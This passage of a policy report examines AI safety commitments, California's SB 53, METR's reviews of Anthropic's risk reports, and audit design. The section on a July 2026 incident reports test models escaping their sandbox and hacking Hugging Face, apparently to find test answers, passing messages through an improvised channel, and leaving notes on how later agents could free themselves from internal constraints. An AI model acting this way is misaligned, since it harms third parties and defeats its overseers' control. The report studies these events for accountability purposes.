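Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one. A comparison of the two texts mostly supports this. Both describe the most dangerous level of cyber ability in almost the same words, but only the older text, the Preparedness Framework, includes an instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The new document also has no counterpart to the clause about misalignment safeguards that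 caused the February dispute. OpenAI promises outside testing under certain conditions in the older text, but the new one says only that it "may" seek such testing.

The legal document goes further than the Preparedness Framework in two respects. It covers harmful manipulation, which the Framework leaves to other policies, and it sets out levels of risk for loss of control, though OpenAI describes most of these as exploratory. OpenAI also makes a general promise in the document not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so this promise gives an attorney general much less to enforce than a specific safeguard would.

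As a result, the documents that researchers usually score and track are not the ones that California can enforce against these two companies.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

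Several of OpenAI's commitments were relevant. Its legal framework lists isolating running models, with limited outbound connections by default, as one of its security measures. In February, OpenAI had described a large system for monitoring its staff's use of its coding models. Its Preparedness Framework had identified models that could bypass isolation and monitoring as a threat to OpenAI's ability to control every other risk.

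The critics mainly argue that OpenAI had plenty of warning. Not For Private Gain, drawing on the company's later disclosures, reports that agents had been exchanging messages through an improvised channel since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not have to stop. The company patched a server that the agents had crashed and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

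OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. It accepted that it needed stronger protections and better monitoring during internal tests, and a spokesperson said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its legal framework. The framework commits the company to isolating its models but doesn't guarantee that the isolation will work, so OpenAI could have isolated them badly and still complied. The framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

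### Why California reportedly required no report

According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state because the act covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The text of the act supports the first reason better than the second. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which relies on reporting by Politico, also concludes that the incident fell outside the rules.

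| What the act counts as a critical safety incident | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No reported deaths, and no reported damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
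| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The exclusion for tests appears only in the provision on deception. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive the company or escape, so the exclusion may not apply. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises the provision without its two qualifications, so a reader of that summary might well think the incident had to be reported.

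Two questions would remain. The first is whether the models used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI or simply broke through its defences. Press reports that an agent left notes explaining how later agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints are some evidence of deception. The second is whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI itself has called it a possible "warning shot" for loss of control. It is therefore arguable that OpenAI had a duty to report, though the common view that it had none is also reasonable.

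OpenAI may have told the state about the break-in anyway, in an incident report or in its regular summaries of internal-use risks, but both are confidential. Within days of OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained access to other organisations' systems. The state law did not prompt these announcements, so outsiders cannot tell how many similar incidents other developers have not disclosed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists better reporting of serious incidents to government among the things California still needs. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the act to models in training.

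### The halt that became a slowdown

The break-in led to another test of OpenAI's commitments. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified safeguards for that level. It had not specified any in advance because it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

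OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run while smaller work continued, according to The Next Web. Not For Private Gain reports that the company restarted its largest run on 28 August, before updating the framework. By then, OpenAI had announced measures for Astra, such as isolated testing and tighter protection of the weights.

The coalition regards these measures as improvised, and argues that a framework revised after an incident has not served its purpose. OpenAI could answer that it has now specified safeguards, and that the clause does not require it to put them in the framework first. The clause also leaves open whether "further development" means all work on a model or only work that makes it more capable. In the pause, unlike in xAI's exemption for coding models, a written threshold had a visible and probably expensive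 effect on a developer. But the clause requiring a halt at that threshold is in OpenAI's voluntary document, so California could not penalise the company for pausing too briefly.

### What California's attorney general has done

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme. According to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), his office was then investigating xAI over sexualised images its chatbot had produced of people without their consent. That investigation did not concern catastrophic risk. Asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

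Bonta acted more openly after the break-in, announcing a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can compel OpenAI to hand over internal records, so the state can examine more than the published documents even though SB 53 gives it no power of inspection.

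It is not clear that SB 53 is the basis for the investigation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta said he was monitoring the industry's compliance with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights laws. SB 53 is not on that list. Bonta also has separate leverage over OpenAI because he approved its restructuring last year in return for binding commitments on safety and security.

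States without a law like SB 53 moved at least as fast. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, two weeks after the disclosure. They cited consumer-protection and data-privacy law, told the company to preserve its records, and asked it to stop this kind of testing until it could show that it could do the testing safely. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena.

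By early December, California had announced no penalty, lawsuit or finding under SB 53 against any developer. The act had been in force for 11 months, and investigations often take longer, so the lack of a case does not show that the state won't enforce it. But no developer has yet learned how a regulator or court would read an ambiguous framework. Even the maximum penalty of $1 million would be very small for OpenAI, which Gallagher reports was worth $730 billion.

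### Why controversies cannot give a rate

In the disputes over releases, the company that wanted to launch the model also decided whether its commitment applied. OpenAI interpreted its own wording, Google judged that older evaluations covered its update, and xAI exempted a coding model from its limit. Clearer drafting would have helped in the OpenAI case, but it would have made little difference with xAI, whose limit was already clear, or with a developer that moves a promise into a document the law does not cover. In the Hugging Face case, legislators had defined a reportable incident so narrowly that the company did not need to interpret anything in its own favour.

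Developers can escape commitments in these ways, but five cases cannot show how often they do. The Midas Project looks for apparent violations, and journalists write about the ones that cause disputes. Kept commitments, such as a promised test run on time, get little publicity. Breaches that leave no trace in public documents are also missing, so the known cases could make developers look either worse or better than they are.

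Suppose, hypothetically, that 420 commitments come due with developers' releases in one year, and outsiders prove that four were breached. If outsiders could check all 420, the breach rate is about 1%. If they could check only 40, the rate is 10% among those and could be higher or lower among the other 380. The cases don't show how many commitments came due or how many outsiders could check, and most of the alleged breaches remain unproven.

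The selection also favours companies that disclose less. OpenAI attracted criticism in February partly because it had published a note about its own ambiguous wording, and in July because it disclosed the break-in. A developer that published less would have given the Midas Project less material. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to randomly sample commitments that had fallen due and check each one against the developer's internal records, including at companies nobody had accused.

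## Outside reviews with inside access: what lay behind the published reports

Nobody has yet drawn such a sample, but since 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared several of Anthropic's reports with internal evidence. Anthropic invited these outside reviews, and the two organizations agreed on what METR could see and publish. The most revealing reviews concern automated AI research. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of better ones, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards for them are ready.

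### How Anthropic's risk reports work

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the public can use, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

For each danger, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and discusses whether it has crossed one of the policy's thresholds. It then gives an overall level of risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also describe any safety goals it missed and notable departures from the safeguards in its previous report.

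As written, this is performance-linked disclosure, but it is voluntary because this policy is not Anthropic's legal framework under SB 53. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to the company's risk reports.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether it is adequate. Several groups see more than the public does.

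| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The final report without redactions |
| All staff with regular clearance | A version with minimal redactions |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, the decision on it and the internal criticism |
| Outside reviewer, if there is one | Every section, possibly split among several reviewers, with cuts only for legal reasons |
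| Public | A redacted version that discloses each cut, usually with a brief reason |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose some of Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewer. The Trust may ask for a review that stays private.

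Otherwise, the policy requires a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar, because the model must have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The responsible scaling officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust decides whether a report is redacted to that extent. Regulators and members of the public cannot demand a review under the policy.

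The August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long and covered events up to 15 July. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested a review of it. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but found that Anthropic disclosed a good deal it did not have to, some of it alarming. The company described agents that had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and an internal model more capable than anything it had released. A ceremonial report would be unlikely to include such things. But Mowshowitz's favourable view assumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, which readers of the public version cannot check.

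### The staff survey in the February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that there was a "very low" risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its tests of whether models could work independently had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

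METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains how the company arrived at that result. Five of the 16 participants first chose an answer other than the lowest, and Anthropic wrote to ask them what they had meant. Four then gave the lowest answer, but the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and counted the missing answer as a no. According to METR, an accurate summary would have been that 15 participants gave the lowest answer after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

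Anthropic had already disclosed in the model's transparency report that it had followed up with five people. METR learned about the missing answer from correspondence with the company, and outsiders could not have discovered it on their own.

The answer options were a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. Fifteen such answers are a poor basis for calling a risk very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

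METR had other complaints about the survey:

- Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it received only summaries of the exchanges.
- The survey told participants that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- In METR's earlier experiments, software developers had judged poorly how much AI affected their own work.
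- Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random and had all agreed, about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had asked whether AI could replace researchers entirely. METR pointed out that AI might run all the experiments while people chose the research direction, and that this alone could speed up progress enormously.

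METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. A company that reaches the right conclusion on weak evidence may keep reaching it after it stops being true, and its readers would have no warning.

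The review seems to have led to some small corrections. METR published two versions of it, one assessing the report as it stood and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, including a correction about the missing answer. But the process was slow. METR began in early March and published on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

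### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR next investigated the possibility that was missing from Anthropic's February argument. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They received test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, internal surveys, and records of how much code staff and AI agents produced. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items and kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews.

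On 5 November METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where the criteria for success are clear. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment, reports that METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

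That range is a judgement based on all the evidence. METR also gave a narrower statistical estimate from a single measure, an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects uncertainty about the trend in the scores, but not about whether the index measures the right thing. METR warned that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. It also said the estimate might be too low, partly because there were signs that some growth rates had risen again recently.

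Staff gave a far more dramatic account in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, where employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR found such reports hard to interpret. Even if they were accurate, a team that writes code 12 times as fast might still have to wait for experiments to finish, so its models would not improve 12 times as fast.

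In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR published a separate review of that part of the August report on 5 November (listed in METR's *Updates*) and found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

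A reader could not have learned this by comparing the two published figures. The August report covered the period to mid-July, while METR's estimate was for October, and the pace may have risen in between. The figures also measure different things, since research can speed up without models improving at the same rate.

The understatement may not have been deliberate. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In September, Anthropic had raised its published estimate to at least 1.5 times. Well-informed people without access to the internal data had underestimated the speed-up by more than Anthropic had, which is good evidence that the access was worth having.

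### What the redactions cost readers

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and say whether the conclusions depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power. That analysis matters a great deal for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

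Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worried METR. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work.

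In its statement on the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR told readers that they could not easily assess the evidence, reconcile it with other sources or draw their own conclusions. They would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together, so a second group of experts might have read the same material differently.

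Anthropic's safety argument is reasonable, because a description of what makes AI research faster could help a less careful developer. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason contributed. Officials could read the full text without publishing it, which would avoid most of the danger. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full text.

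The redactions did less damage than ordinary silence would have. In Dye's model, a company can hide a bad result because readers don't know whether it has one. Here Anthropic could withhold details, but METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, even unwelcome ones. METR also told readers what kinds of evidence were missing and that its conclusions depended on that evidence.

METR has worked with lighter redactions in other reviews. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work, and judged the redactions justified on balance. For a review of a similar report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text. Anthropic has much stronger commercial reasons to hide its research methods than to hide why it thinks a model won't sabotage its work.

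### The same threshold in a securities filing

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, meaning two years' progress in one, and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. If models had been improving ninefold each year, for example, they would now have to improve 81-fold in a year. The earlier rate must come from a period before AI contributed significantly to the research, and Anthropic decides what that rate was.

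In August Anthropic had said that it did not meet this definition. On 5 November Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, judging by the assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Five days later, in an amended registration statement for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

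The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the filing, but doesn't prove it. McCandlish had already promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to the policy. The company also had a separate reason to be careful, because the penalties for misleading statements to investors are much more severe than SB 53's penalties for misleading statements about safety.

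| | California's SB 53 | Federal securities law, for a public offering |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | People whom a catastrophe could harm | People who buy the shares |
| Who can bring a case | The state attorney general | Buyers of the shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| What the company must get right | Statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with its framework | Every fact that a reasonable investor would consider important |
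| Honest mistakes | A good-faith exception | The company can be liable to buyers without any intent to mislead |
| What it may cost | Up to $1 million per violation | Buyers' losses, up to the offering price |

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's offering could raise up to $64.4 billion. If a material omission in the registration statement later cost buyers 5% of that, their claim would be worth about $3.2 billion, more than 3,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Someone injured in an AI catastrophe has no comparable claim under SB 53, although Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* suggests that courts could use published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care.

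The commission's staff also review a registration statement before investors can rely on it. They may ask the company to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June, nearly five months before the public saw a version. California does not review developers' transparency reports in this way.

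Investor law is still a poor substitute for safety law. It requires a company to disclose what matters to the value of its shares, and a danger to the public may hardly affect that value. Faster research may even attract investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which discusses an earlier version of the filing, Mowshowitz describes using AI to improve AI as Anthropic's core business plan and complains that the company plays down the dangers and mentions existential risk only briefly. Anthropic's statement about the threshold was also partly a forecast. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, an honest opinion that turns out wrong is generally not a false statement, unless the company makes it misleading by leaving out facts about the opinion's basis.

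Meeting the threshold should also affect future risk reports, because the policy's plan for this stage includes having at least one expert, disinterested outsider review them. But a separate rule makes a full review compulsory only once a particular model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its announcement partly on models it had not yet built, so it could argue that this rule does not apply yet.

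### Access by invitation

METR's reviews are some of the best evidence that outside scrutiny of an AI developer can work. METR found a miscounted answer, a survey that could not support the conclusion Anthropic drew from it, and a public report that understated how fast the company was moving. It could not have found any of these from published documents alone. METR kept its access despite repeatedly criticising Anthropic, and Anthropic's responsible scaling officer said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

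But Anthropic decided whether the reviews would happen and what METR could publish. For the May review, it had a general right to veto publication. It did not use this right or redact anything, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can block a report may soften it without being asked, and readers would never learn of a vetoed review. Anthropic's current policy is better on this point because it lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information.

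The reviewer also needs the developer to invite it back. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from developers, but that they give it free access to their models. METR exists to examine frontier models, so it would lose much of its purpose if developers withdrew that access. The Trust could protect reviewers from this pressure by requesting reviews itself, but its independence is limited. Observer reports that under the structure planned for the listing, the Trust would elect a majority of the board, while Anthropic's seven founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

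Few other developers have allowed anything similar. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies could escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In October, OpenAI let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. But every review on METR's list that covers a company's own risk report concerns Anthropic, and METR has published no comparable study of how fast research is accelerating at any other developer.

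Developers that invite reviewers probably differ from those that don't. They may have less to hide, or care more about what safety researchers think of them. The errors METR found at Anthropic are therefore weak evidence of how accurate other developers' reports are, and those reports could well be worse.

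## Audits: how a safety claim can be checked, and experiments on auditors

A law can require audits even of developers that would never invite a reviewer. Illinois will require them from 2028. An auditor checks a developer's conduct against stated criteria and signs a conclusion, whereas METR largely chose its own questions in its review at Anthropic. No US state has yet made an AI developer undergo a safety audit, so most of the evidence on compulsory audits comes from audits of factories, employers and online platforms.

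### Auditing one promise

Suppose a developer promises to test every substantially modified model for dangerous abilities before release, and an auditor has to find out whether it did so last year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how such audits could work. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers.

The auditor first needs criteria, including a definition of "substantially modified". Under the state laws, the developer writes this definition in its own safety framework. Google's Deep Think update shows how much can depend on the definition. If it is vague, the auditor can accept the developer's reading or apply a stricter one and explain why. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures of success, and to write them down before seeing any results so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

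Next, the auditor requests a list of every version released during the year, with the test results, their dates and the name of whoever approved each release. A developer that forgot to test a version may also have left it off the list, so the auditor should compare the list with records kept for other reasons, such as logs of which versions customers used and how staff allocated computing power.

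There may be too many versions to examine them all. Suppose the developer released 60 and failed to test three. If the auditor picks 15 at random, the chance of missing all three is

(45 × 44 × 43) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 41%

With a sample of 30, the chance falls to 12%. The auditor would have to examine 38 of the 60 to bring it below 5%. Finding rare breaches by random sampling therefore means checking many releases, and an auditor might do better to look first at those that staff had to rush.

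The auditor reruns the test on a few of the sampled versions and compares the results with the developer's. The auditor also has to confirm that customers received the version the developer tested, with the same settings. A developer might test a model with strict filters, then relax them a week later because customers complained.

Auditors can learn things from interviews that are missing from the records. A written procedure may require staff to stop a release after a failed test, but an engineer might tell the auditor that managers usually grant an exception.

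Before signing the report, the auditor shows the developer a draft so that the developer can correct factual errors, and records any objections. If the developer has refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The conclusion should name the model versions, settings and dates it covers, because a model can change within weeks. The developer's board would receive the full report, and the public might get a redacted one.

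An auditor can ask three questions about this promise, and a good answer to one says little about the next.

| Question | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have a testing procedure? | Written policy, release checklist, named staff | Staff may ignore it |
| Did staff follow it? | Dated results for sampled versions, approvals, interviews | The tests may miss the danger |
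| Does it work? | The auditor's own tests and attacks, incidents after release | There may be dangers that nobody knows how to test for |

Checking that a procedure exists is easy, which helps explain why the audits Michael Power studied in Britain so often went no further. Finding out whether the procedure works takes technical skill, time and access to the models, and may not be possible with current science.

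### How much checking stands behind a conclusion

Auditors in other industries offer two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable, neither of which amounts to certainty. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly questions staff and reviews documents, then reports finding no sign that the company's claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough direct evidence to state that the claim is correct in all important respects. Companies' annual accounts usually get reasonable assurance, while their quarterly accounts get limited assurance at most.

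An auditor who examined 15 of 60 versions could truthfully report finding no untested release even if three of the 60 were untested. A random sample of 15 would have a 41% chance of missing all three. A reader who takes the report to mean that every version was tested may therefore trust the audit too much.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI developers. The costs are their own loose estimates.

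| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What could still escape notice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Internal records, interviews across the company, models with safeguards removed | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
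| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 2 auditors can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked test results, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Levels 3 and 4 were not feasible when the paper appeared in January. Many of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. Contributors other than Brundage do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

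They also warn that an auditor can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, the public chatbot may be well protected while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. An audit of our example promise would miss that model because the promise applies only to models the developer releases.

### The Illinois audit clause

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The bill requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

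The auditor examines compliance with one section of the act. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, this section covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks and misleading statements. It requires developers to follow their frameworks, so the auditor should check whether they did. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as covering the act's requirements in general. But the duty to report serious incidents is in a different section, so on a literal reading an auditor could approve a developer that had failed to report one.

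The auditor must state in the audit report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff real power to carry out the rules. But the clause does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether safeguards work. If a framework promises only "appropriate" tests, the auditor can hardly find a breach.

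The independence rules prohibit either party from having a financial interest in the other, and the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee, and can hire someone else the following year. The rules don't limit how many years an auditor can work for the same developer, or how much of the auditor's income can come from that developer.

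The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, although the attorney general might obtain the full text in an investigation.

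A developer that fails to get the audit risks the act's ordinary fines, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is no more than the estimated cost of a single level 2 audit in Brundage and colleagues' paper. Bad publicity would probably be a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

It is also unclear who will do the audits. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, objected in May that the bill would let his next-door neighbour be the auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The final text requires "demonstrated competence", including experience with experts in frontier model safety, and Curran became a co-sponsor. But in an opinion piece in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski point out that these auditors will have no licence, no registry and no board to discipline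 them. They run an AI assurance company and so have a commercial interest in the new profession, but the act's text supports their description.

The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found no criteria for auditing frontier AI that were both generally accepted and detailed enough. Accounting firms know how to audit but may lack the technical knowledge, while Latham & Watkins expects many AI safety researchers to lack audit experience or the required independence. Among other states, Virginia has commissioned a study of licensing, and California has passed laws to develop standards and set up a register of AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

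### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The regulator certified auditors every two years, no auditor could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

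The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
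- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that they might. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare what auditors reported under each system with what the engineers measured.

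Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and 7% above it. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors also reported too few very low readings, which suggests that some wrote down a figure slightly under the limit instead of measuring.

| Readings for particulates | Auditors, old system | Engineers, old system | Auditors, new system | Engineers, new system |
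|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports than in the engineers' checks. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where they had been randomly assigned. This suggests that the improvement came mainly from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors joining the new system.

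Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The more accurate audits led the dirtiest plants to cut pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These plants had reason to fear the regulator, which rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small violations but threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

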